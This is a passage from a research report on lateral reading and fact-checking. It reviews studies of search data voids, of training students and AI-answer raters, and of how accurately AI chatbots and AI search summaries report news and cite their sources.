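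Searchers cannot count on a search engine to warn them about unreliable results. Google used to place a banner above some results saying that they might not contain reliable information. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. The banner appeared for about 2 queries in 10,000 in October 2023 and for none in September 2024, although the average quality of the sites had barely changed. It never appeared when a query restricted the results to one website, even a site with the lowest possible quality score.

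Using their own model, Robertson and colleagues classified between 0.44 and 1.16 percent of the results pages as low-quality data voids, at least 29 times as many as Google had marked. That is still a small share, especially since social media users had urged others to try these queries. Pages that mix one or two unreliable sites with better ones are probably a much more common hazard than complete voids.

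### Which of these findings are causal

Study 1 provides the clearest evidence of cause because participants were randomly assigned to receive the search instructions. The extra 5.7 points are therefore probably an effect of those instructions, but not necessarily of searching in general, because participants also had to find a link and could fall back on a source they distrusted. In a further experiment, Aslett and colleagues left out some of the instructions and found similar effects, so the exact wording is less likely to explain the result.

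Study 5 also assigned people at random, but 62 percent of the search group dropped out after consenting, compared with 20 percent of the control group. The researchers blame the search group's browser extension, which switched off if users left a results page within five seconds. Those who remained in the two groups were similar on the traits the researchers measured, but they may have differed in others, such as patience. The 10.7-point figure is therefore less reliable than the smaller one from study 1.

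Studies 2 to 4 had no group that rated the same article twice without searching, so some people might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since study 1 found an effect of similar size without asking anyone twice, but it does affect the figures of 17.6 and 5.8 percent.

Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that bad search results caused the false beliefs is only correlational. People whose results included at least 10 percent unreliable sites believed false articles more often than the control group did, while people who saw only very reliable sites did not. But participants chose their own search terms, so someone who already half believed in an engineered famine might have been more likely both to type the phrase and to believe the article afterwards.

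People who saw very reliable results were no less likely to believe false articles than people who never searched. Data voids may explain why searching harmed some people, but not why it failed to help those who saw reliable results. Perhaps the reliable pages did not address the claim, or people did not read them closely.

### Whether lateral reading is to blame

The participants searched, but most probably did not read laterally as the Stanford checkers did. They were told to look for evidence about the claim, but were not told to find out who published the article or to look through the results before choosing one. Under SIFT, they would have asked about the publisher first, and many of the false articles came from sites with poor reputations. Aslett and colleagues similarly describe their subject as searching with limited guidance, note that programmes such as Civic Online Reasoning teach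 more than that, and say that lateral reading deserves further testing.

The experiments are strong evidence against telling people to "look it up" without further guidance. They also show a risk for lateral readers, who use the same search engines and may word their queries just as badly.

Searching can improve people's judgments even without training. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had online workers rate how misleading 368 articles were. Some workers only read the article, while others had to search for evidence and submit a link. The correlation between a single worker's ratings and a journalist's was 0.46 without searching and 0.52 with it. Searching also reduced the number of workers whose average rating was needed to predict a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist could,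 from about eight to between three and four.

Nearly half of these articles came from a collection that Aslett, Sanderson and others had assembled, and the workers rated them in March 2020, around the time of study 3. The age of the articles therefore can't easily explain the conflicting results, but the way the workers were selected might. Only 28 percent of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41 percent of those assigned only to read, so, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge, the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with.

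The two teams also measured different things. Aslett's main figures cover only false articles, whereas a correlation covers all the articles together. If searching raises belief in false articles a little and in true articles a lot, it can bring ratings closer to the journalists' overall. That would fit studies 1 and 5, but not study 3, in which belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones.

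*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a result that more directly favours searching. After 104 people looked online for information about misleading videos, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, they were sceptical from the start, and again there was no comparison group that answered twice without searching.

An experiment could settle whether lateral reading itself or a lack of training is at fault. Researchers would randomly assign people to judge articles without searching, after searching with only a general instruction, or after searching with training in how to look up the publisher and choose neutral search terms. The articles would need to be recent and include true ones from obscure sites. The researchers would separately count the false articles people accepted and the true articles they rejected. If the trained group still accepted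 more false articles than the group that did not search, lateral reading itself would be at fault. To test the role of data voids, the researchers could also randomly show people either good or bad search results about the same article.

### When the results page opens with an AI summary

Since those experiments, search engines have begun to put an AI-written answer above the links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview, its name for this summary, for 64.7 percent of queries phrased as questions but only 9.5 percent of the others. A checker who wants to compare sources can therefore often avoid the summary by typing keywords instead of a question.

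Whether she should avoid it depends partly on the search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots with internet access and four search engines, three of which regularly produced AI summaries.

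The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries did so less often, but still in most cases. Google's usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed least often, followed by ordinary search results and then AI summaries.

The comparison favored ordinary search because a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, even though a user might have clicked on a bad link on a page that passed. The chatbots still did better than ordinary search, but this advantage may partly explain why the summaries did worse than the links. Every story in the test was false, so a tool that denied everything would have scored perfectly. NewsGuard had also already investigated every story, so the results may not hold for claims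 that nobody has checked. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

The citations under a summary need checking too. Xu and colleagues divided the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of them. NPR correctly reports this as about one in nine, but says the unsupported claims "lacked citations", apart from a small fraction that were fabricated. In the paper, the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 percent of all claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7 percent. More than a third of the unsupported claims therefore disagreed with their own sources, which a reader of NPR's article would learn only by checking the paper.

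The sites that AI Overviews cited were on average more credible than the others on the first page of results. But Xu and colleagues found little connection between a source's quality and how accurately the summary reported it, so checking a claim still requires opening the page, even when the source is reputable. Some statements also have no cited page to check. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical AI Overviews, the researchers could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements against a cited source. One summary included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not in any of the cited pages.

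Caulfield told NPR that outside his areas of expertise, he now prefers to look for sources with a chatbot or Google's AI mode before using a traditional search engine. Chatbots can find debunkings in languages he does not read, and in one case the only one available was in Turkish. He also recommends asking the chatbot to take a second look at the evidence and sources, which he says usually improves the answer. This approach is based on one expert's experience and is not a tested method, and raters whose employers forbid AI tools cannot use it.

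A checker who starts with an AI answer should read all of it and treat it as a list of leads. Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The statement that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the answer's sixth paragraph. Searching the magazine's own website for the story would have been a better test than checking whether other pages repeated it.

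Data voids affect AI answers as well. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Neutral wording is therefore still a sensible precaution with a chatbot, and "Who damaged the monastery?" is a safer question than "Why did Ukraine bomb it?"

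## Teaching and testing the skill in people who are not professionals

In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, some people came to believe false claims after searching for evidence. They had been told to search but not taught how. Students who get four to six hours of lessons become far more likely to leave an unfamiliar website and look up who is behind it, although they often misread what they find. None of these studies tested people who rate AI answers for a living, so the results are only a rough guide to what rater training could achieve.

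### What a few hours of lessons can do

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) used the strongest design, in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*. They tested a set of lessons called Civic Online Reasoning with about 500 students taking a required government course in an urban school district in the American Midwest in spring 2019. They randomly assigned groups either to spend six 50-minute lessons on judging online sources or to follow the usual syllabus.

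*It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), an article from Stanford's education school, reports that students who were taught the skill doubled their scores between the first and final tests but still earned only half of the possible points. The article opens with a stronger claim, that the students became twice as likely to spot questionable websites. The doubled score does not show that, because the test also asked students to judge an anonymous photograph and compare two displays of data.

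Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Lateral Reading*, added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course. Students watched a video, judged a source themselves, and then watched a recording of a researcher judging the same source. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, evaluated a programme using results from only one of the eleven American colleges and universities where it ran. The same four instructors taught classes with and without the lessons.

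| Study | Learners | Teaching | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineburg and colleagues | About 500 high-school students | Six 50-minute lessons over three months | Yes, assigned at random | Taught students' scores doubled, to half of the possible points |
| Breakstone and colleagues | 87 undergraduates | Four one-hour modules, one a week | None | Average rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13 |
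| Brodsky and colleagues | 230 first-year college students | Six class sessions and three homework assignments | Yes, the same instructors' other classes | Taught students averaged 2.22 out of 4 afterwards, the others 1.15 |

In the third study, students said how much they trusted four pieces of online content and explained why. An answer earned 4 points if the student had searched elsewhere and judged the content correctly, 3 if the student had searched but misjudged it, and 1 if the student had only reacted to the page. Before the lessons, the taught and untaught groups both averaged about 1.2, and the untaught group's average barely changed afterward. This makes it less likely that the gain in the nutrition course came just from taking a similar test twice.

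Results varied widely among the taught students. After the lessons, 61 percent earned full marks on at least one of the four problems. They did best on the "fake news" problems, where 44 percent earned full marks. Only 14 percent did so on the problems about sources promoting a cause, such as a mining association's video about coal technology. Raters probably encounter sources like the mining association more often than outright hoaxes.

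The teacher also made a difference, as one instructor's students did better than another's although all four instructors had the same slides and script. Students who attempted more homework improved more, but they may have been more diligent to begin with. The people who designed the lessons also helped evaluate them in all three studies. Caulfield, whose fact-checking moves the college programme taught, co-wrote the paper about it.

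Wineburg and colleagues published lesson plans that include two sources with misleading appearances. The Against Malaria Foundation's website has a simple design, a .com address and prominent requests for money, but it belongs to a well-respected charity. Joseph Mercola's Twitter profile describes him as a physician with a popular health website, and he had more than 280,000 followers. But according to Wikipedia, American regulators had warned him three times about illegal claims for health products. The teacher reads each page vertically in front of the class, and groups of students then look up who is behind it. Including the charity matters because students who see only bad sources can learn to distrust everything.

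The team had first tried the lessons on 441 students elsewhere. After that trial, it decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly and gave more of the time to lateral reading.

### Leaving the site and still getting it wrong

Teaching people to leave a website is easier than teaching them to evaluate what they find elsewhere. Breakstone and colleagues asked their students whether they would trust a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change and has received money from fossil fuel companies. Before the modules, 3 of the 87 students consulted another source, and afterwards 67 did. But only 36 of those 67 raised sound doubts about the site. The other 31 either judged it credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

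*Measuring what matters*, a study of what different tests reveal about students' reasoning, found the same problem among students whose ninth-grade biology teacher gave them five hour-long lessons during the 2021–22 school year. Attempts at lateral reading on a similar climate question rose from 8 to 67 of 109 responses (7 to 61 percent). Yet some students who looked the site up concluded that it was credible because engineers worked for the organisation or because large companies such as Exxon Mobil funded it.

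A student in the nutrition course also found that Exxon had funded the site, and wrote that this "automatically" raised doubts. The two readings are opposite, and neither is quite right. An oil company gains if people doubt that burning oil warms the planet, so its funding is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't prove that a statement on the site is false. Learners therefore need practice asking what a sponsor would gain if readers believed the page, and deciding how much that should count.

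### Why a screenshot cannot test the skill

Many misinformation studies show people a headline or a picture of a post and ask them to rate its credibility. Someone who sees only a picture has to judge the post by its wording and appearance, which is vertical reading. Such a test can't distinguish people who would have looked up the publisher from people who wouldn't, and it may give lower scores to the first group, whose instinct is better.

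*Measuring what matters* gives an example from an earlier study of an educational game. Players rated invented tweets, including one about a worldwide rise of left-wing extremist groups that was meant to look manipulative. The magazine *Foreign Policy* has published an article with a similar headline, "Far-right extremism is a global problem". Someone who had learned to reject such headlines would reject the magazine too, although a quick search would show that it is a credible source.

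A better test gives people a live website, lets them search, and asks them to explain their conclusion in writing. The explanation shows whether they left the site, what they found and how they used it. Only the explanations revealed that some students saw Exxon's funding as a reason to trust a site.

Written answers take time to score, so the researchers also tried multiple-choice questions. In one, students chose the better starting point for research on gun control: a Wikipedia entry with more than 200 linked citations, or a personal page on Duke University's website that reproduced material from the National Rifle Association. The wrong options were based on the mistakes students had made most often in earlier written answers. The share of correct answers on this question and a parallel one about animal testing rose from 6 percent before the lessons to 59 percent after.

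Multiple-choice questions are an easy way to find out whether people still hold common misconceptions. However, someone could answer correctly by memorising that Wikipedia is useful and .edu addresses prove little, without being able to investigate anything. The format is therefore more suitable for a first screening than for finally deciding who can do the work.

Brodsky and colleagues found a possible shortcut for scoring written answers. They searched the answers for words such as "googl", "wiki" and "looked up", and combined the result with whether the student's trust rating was correct. This crude method agreed with human scorers about whether an answer had earned full marks in about 97 percent of cases. It would probably work less well in a hiring test, where candidates could learn to include the right words.

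Asking people whether they read laterally is no substitute for watching them. The students in that study said beforehand that they used such strategies between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7 percent had searched and reached the right conclusion on at least one problem. They also correctly answered 74 percent of the questions about how the media work, but the taught students who later earned full marks on a problem had known no more about this than those who never did. A questionnaire about habits or general media knowledge would therefore be a poor entry test for raters.

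Tests that use live web content need maintenance. One of the YouTube videos in the college study disappeared between the first test and the second, and the researchers had to replace it.

### Whether the skill lasts and transfers

The evidence on lasting effects extends to about six weeks after the lessons. CTRL-F, a Canadian school programme, reports in *The Evidence* that students' use of lateral reading rose from 11 to 59 percent and that the skills "stick". Sunny South News (2021) reports that a test six weeks after the lessons found no loss of skill. These figures come from the programme itself. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, studied 2,278 students who took the programme, of whom 994 also took a delayed test. If the students who missed that test had forgotten more than those who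 took it, the results would overstate how well the skills last.

There is encouraging evidence that the skill carries over to new topics. The modules in the nutrition course used examples about food and health, and students still improved on tests about social and political subjects. However, the instructions reminded them that they could open a new tab and search. These studies did not observe students' everyday browsing, so it is unclear how often they would think to search without a reminder. This matters less for raters, whose instructions can include a reminder on every task.

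### Paying people to be right

People may know how to check a source and still not bother. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues tested whether money or advice would make people more likely to check in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (2022). In two experiments with 5,387 people in Britain, each participant judged whether one Facebook post about science was valid, and could leave the page to search first. Some saw a pop-up with tips on lateral reading and click restraint. Others would get double their 70-pence fee for a correct answer.

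The second experiment used sources that few participants knew, and is the more relevant one for raters.

| Condition | Correct answers | Median time on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Tips | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Payment for accuracy | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Both | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

Payment clearly raised the share of correct answers, while the slight effect of the tips could be due to chance. But the tips did more than payment to increase the number of people who said they had used the recommended techniques. Some of these people may have searched without much effort, since the median time spent on the post was only one second longer with tips than without. Depending on the condition, 13 to 22 percent of the people who reported using the techniques had never left the page.

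The pop-up is a weak test of teaching because the median participant looked at it for only 11 seconds. The experiment shows that on-screen advice cannot replace lessons. It also suggests that trained raters will check more carefully if accuracy affects their pay. But in the first experiment, where the posts came from a mix of familiar and unfamiliar sources, payment made little difference to the share of correct answers (80.1 percent against 78.2).

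Paying people to be accurate may also work less well on political claims. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* describes an experiment that offered half of 350 American crowd workers ten cents for each message they classified correctly. The paper concludes that partisan belief in new misinformation was resistant to this incentive.

A company can pay raters for accuracy only where it already knows the right answer, such as on test items mixed in with the ordinary work. Paying raters for agreeing with each other would be easier, but it would reward them for guessing what others will say. Paying a fixed sum per task encourages accuracy even less, because the time spent on each search lowers a rater's hourly earnings.

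### What help from an AI does to the skill

A company might prefer to give raters an AI assistant and skip most of the training. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT's Media Lab, tested whether such help teaches people anything. It followed 67 people, recruited online in the United States and Britain, for a month. In each of three online sessions, participants judged four captioned news pictures, half of them fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

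Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when people used the chatbot. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people no longer recognised fake items as fake. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could have been due to chance. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says that unassisted performance fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started". This is a mistake, because the week 0 figure was also measured after people had used the chatbot.

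The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so dependence on the chatbot is only one possible explanation. People may have grown bored by the third session and put less effort into the last few items. An earlier experiment with 80 people, which Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, found no such harm. Accuracy rose from about 60 to 90 percent with AI and returned to 60 percent on new items without it. Both experiments tested whether people could spot fake pictures and captions, which is a different task from investigating a publisher.

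Before the month-long study began, Rani and colleagues removed the 6 of 55 items that their system had misclassified. This should worry anyone planning to assist raters in this way, because participants practised with an assistant more reliable than it would have been on unselected items, so they had little reason to learn when to doubt it.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison group that the MIT study lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 640 American adults to three groups. One group read an AI summary with a verdict and sources. Another used an interactive version, where they chose which kinds of evidence to look at and formed a judgment along the way. The third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people, who checked a claim by searching for themselves. About ten days afterwards, everyone who returned judged claims they had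 not seen before, without the AI.

| Condition | Correct right after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Interactive AI | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

The comparison among the three randomised groups is solid. Both kinds of AI help produced large immediate gains, but neither made people better at judging new claims than those who had read unrelated news. Neither made them clearly worse, at least after one session.

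The high score for people who searched on their own is much less certain. Churina and colleagues recruited this group separately, and fewer than half of its members returned for the follow-up. They report that the group still leads after a pessimistic correction for the dropouts. But it is hard to see why checking a claim once, without any teaching, would make people 16 points better at judging unfamiliar claims ten days later. According to the paper, participants did the follow-up without any tool. If that ruled out web searches, the test couldn't measure search skill. If some people looked the claims up anyway, as they had the first time, that alone might explain the group's lead.

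The two studies also bear on whether an assistant should ask questions instead of giving answers. Danry told MIT News that AI systems which "ask" are better at helping people learn than those which "tell". In the MIT data, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions did somewhat better on fake items afterwards, but this was one barely significant correlation among many. The interactive version of Althea was closer to asking, but taught no more than the summary did. This may not have been a pure test, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the interactive version gave no verdict or gave one after the evidence.

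### What rater training and entry tests need

Six hours of training spread over several weeks is a reasonable starting point, since the courses that worked were about that long. About half the time could go to finding out who is behind a page and half to interpreting the search results, where so many students failed. The examples should include trustworthy sites that look plain, untrustworthy sites that look polished, and organisations with an obvious interest that are still right about a particular fact. Trainees should write down their conclusion and reasons before they see how an experienced checker handled the same source.

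Raters should first practise without AI help. There is fairly good evidence that using AI does not teach the skill, though only weak evidence that it damages it. Raters who will have an assistant at work can then practise with one that makes mistakes, so that they learn to check it. A short retest after two or three months would be prudent, because nobody has shown that the effects of training last beyond about six weeks.

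An entry test should use live pages on subjects the training did not cover. Candidates should have a browser and a realistic time limit, and the test should record which pages they open. Scorers need to mark the search and the conclusion separately, because someone who never leaves the page needs different teaching from someone who finds the sponsor but misunderstands it. At least one item should have no findable answer, so that candidates can show they know when to stop.

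Four items are too few for a hiring decision. If candidates only have to judge whether each source is reliable, one who guesses will get at least three of four right about 31 percent of the time, but at least nine of twelve only about 7 percent of the time. Requiring a sound written reason makes passing the longer test by guessing even less likely. Twelve items at three to five minutes each would take up to an hour, which is expensive for a company that hires thousands of raters. The company could screen applicants with multiple-choice questions and give the live test only to those who pass. It should expect to turn some trained people away, because even after six class sessions and homework, two in five of the college students did not earn full marks on any problem.

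## What changes when the text comes from an AI model

Most fact-checking methods depend on a person or an organisation being responsible for the text. Magazine checkers question the writer, political fact-checkers contact the politician, and lateral readers look up the publisher. When a model wrote the text, raters have nobody to question or look up. Methods that examine claims and evidence still work, though some take more effort.

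| Checkers' practice | Does it carry over? | What changes with an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is behind the text | Only for cited pages | Knowing which company made the model is little help with a particular sentence |
| Working from an annotated draft | Partly | The answer may have links, but nobody has confirmed that the pages contain the claims |
| Asking the author what worries them | No | The rater has to work out which claims are risky |
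| Marking every checkable claim first | Yes | True and false statements sound alike, so it is dangerous to skip those that sound right |
| Going to the original source | Yes | For a claim without a link, the rater has to search from scratch |
| Telephoning people in the story | Rarely | Raters have to rely on transcripts, recordings and official records |
| Asking what the text leaves out | Yes | A missing date or condition can make a correct sentence misleading |
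| Neutral search terms and click restraint | Yes | Copying the answer's wording may bring up the same pages that misled the model |
| Getting a second opinion | With care | Another AI model may make the same mistake |
| Recording the steps | Yes | The rater should also save the answer, because the chatbot may answer differently tomorrow |

### No author to question

Knowing who runs ChatGPT is much less useful for judging its answers than knowing who runs a website is for judging its pages. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Between 18 and 22 percent of answers had a significant accuracy problem, depending on the assistant, so knowing which company made the assistant would have helped the journalists very little in judging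 whether an answer was accurate.

The subject of the question mattered more. Leaving aside sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant fault, compared with 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a fast-moving story.

A rater can still usefully ask who is behind the pages an answer cites, and investigate those pages the way the Stanford checkers did.

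Losing the author is more serious. A rater can ask a chatbot what worries it most, as Rolzhausen asks her authors, and will get a fluent reply. But the model generates that reply the same way it generated the first answer, and the reply may not describe how that answer was produced. The same problem arises when a rater asks where a fact came from, because the model produces both the claim and the proof, as Relotius did with his emails.

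In the EBU study, assistants made many false statements about their own sources. In 54 percent of Gemini's answers, the journalists found a claim about sourcing that was wrong or impossible to verify. Asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the key factors "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. Perplexity and ChatGPT sometimes said that a broadcaster had published nothing on a subject when it had. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that he had not, according to the broadcaster. Every prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to name broadcasters it had not used.

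A model's comments on its sources can still be useful leads. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, ChatGPT's output included a warning that the reported number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. A rater should check this warning by tracing the number before relying on it.

Claims without a link take the most work, because the rater may need a whole search to check one sentence. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about Chinese exports, but many of the figures were on neither of the pages it cited, and SRF's journalist found them almost impossible to verify. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. A claim without a source may still be true, so a rater should not mark it false for that reason alone.

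### What journalists found when they graded AI answers

The EBU and the BBC based their 30 main questions on what audiences had searched for, such as who the Pope was and how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. In May and June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of the four assistants in 14 languages. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the answers.

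The journalists judged each answer on five criteria:

- whether its facts and direct quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported its claims
- whether it separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

The possible ratings for each criterion were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

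Of the 2,709 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had at least a minor one. Significant issues were most often with sourcing (31 percent of answers), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and context (14 percent).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant issue with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
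| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Across the other three assistants, about 34 percent of answers had a significant issue.

Some answers contradicted themselves. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and also gave the date of his death. Other errors were harder to notice. Perplexity's account of a strike by Birmingham refuse collectors included two quotations that did not appear in the cited articles and a third that it had reworded. It presented two of the three under the heading "Key Quotes". Overall, 12 percent of the answers with direct quotations had a significant problem with those quotations.

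A single grade for a whole answer hides any mix of accurate and inaccurate parts. NPR instead checked whether each answer began accurately, whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It rated answers that passed only some of these tests "muddled". This is better than a simple pass or fail, but a company that wants to correct a model also needs to know which sentence was wrong.

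The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between companies, but not bias against AI answers in general. Project teams also reviewed every significant issue the journalists reported, which should have removed many false alarms but would have done less to find errors the journalists missed.

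The error rates are also old. ChatGPT was then using GPT-4o and Gemini was using 2.5 Flash, and the best current models are far more capable. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51 percent in its first study, which used answers from December 2024, to 37 percent in this one. Significant problems with accuracy fell less, from 31 to 25 percent. The comparison is rough because the first study used paid versions of at least three of the assistants, which should have improved its answers, but probably also asked about more rapidly developing stories, which should have made them worse.

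No later round of the EBU study seems to have followed by the summer of 2026. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on a July EBU event, still used the October 2025 figures. The closest newer study is by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This does not show that accuracy has got worse since the EBU study, because the questions were different and "at least one factual error" is a stricter test than a significant issue.

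In a harder test published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published its own articles about them. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted as real an AI-generated picture of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Full Fact lists six mistakes made after its articles appeared, five of which repeated earlier ones, so publishing a fact-check does not guarantee that a chatbot will use it. The list covers only failures, mostly on pictures and videos chosen because they had misled people, so it does not show how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use.

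Full Fact's benchmark is closer to ordinary use. Its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and many of the answers were reliable. The errors included outdated facts presented as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a few clear cases where a model's answer to the same question changed, so a rater's verdict applies to one answer on one date.

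### Why polish and references are weak evidence

On the web, a professional appearance was already a weak sign of reliability. It is weaker still in AI answers because nearly all of them, accurate or not, have correct grammar, a clear structure and a confident tone, and many have references.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and 20 are wrong, and 95 percent of each group look polished. The rater will see 76 polished answers that are correct and 19 that are wrong. A polished answer therefore has an 80 percent chance of being correct, the same as an answer the rater has not yet looked at.

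References look like evidence, and they reassured most of the historians in the Stanford study. But in the EBU results, the assistant with better sourcing was not noticeably more accurate. Gemini had significant sourcing problems almost five times as often as Copilot, while the two had significant accuracy problems about equally often.

Even a link to a respected publisher gave little protection against errors. Of ChatGPT's 135 answers with significant factual inaccuracies, 61 cited the broadcaster grading them but misreported its material. For Copilot, it was 77 of 124. The journalists grading the answers had an advantage that raters lack, because they were checking them against their own organisation's reporting.

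The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some references as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but do not support the claims. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. A long list may impress a rater who does not open the links, and checking the irrelevant ones wastes time.

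Links can also point to pages that don't exist. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that three of the assistants had invented addresses, some on broadcasters' own websites. A dead link is a good reason to search for the claim independently, although genuine pages disappear too. A reference gives a rater evidence only once the rater has opened it.

An assistant's confidence is an equally poor guide to accuracy. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full EBU dataset, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's first study. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had offered an explanation when the correct answer was that nobody knew. The EBU cites OpenAI research suggesting that models guess because training and testing reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Raters can make this worse by marking down "nobody knows yet" as unhelpful when it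 is the most accurate answer available.

### Judging the pages an assistant cites

A rater cannot investigate the author of an AI answer, so the assessment depends heavily on the pages it cites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, EACL, 2026) examined separately whether the sources were credible (trustworthiness) and whether the answer was grounded in them (support). The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics.

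The study is a good model for a rating form because an answer can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Its ranking of assistants is less useful, since companies change their models and search systems.

Source quality probably affects accuracy as well. In NPR's test, media aligned with the Chinese, Iranian or Russian state appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. This is only a correlation. Some stories may have had little reliable coverage, which would have made both good sources and the right answer harder to find.

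Lateral reading works well on some of the sources in the EBU study. When Czech Radio asked ChatGPT and Copilot a question, both answered using a website that Czech military intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. A search for the site's name would probably have revealed this in less time than it takes to read the article.

Checking the publisher would not have caught some other bad citations. Copilot stated that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Gemini used a comedy segment from Radio France as serious evidence in its answer about Musk's alleged salute. Both broadcasters are reputable, so the rater would have had to notice the article's date or recognise the segment as satire. The Stanford tasks hardly tested this, because they were mostly about identifying who was behind a site. With an AI answer, the rater also has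 to judge whether the cited page is suitable evidence for the claim.

### How people check AI answers

Most people say they check AI answers, but fewer describe anything like lateral reading. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. An open-ended question asked whether, why and how they checked AI output. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes, but only 25 percent described comparing the result with other sources.

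Many people in the other 50 percentage points may do more than glance at the answer but not have explained their method. But people also tend to overstate such habits, as the college students in the previous section did. The true share who leave the answer to look for evidence could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

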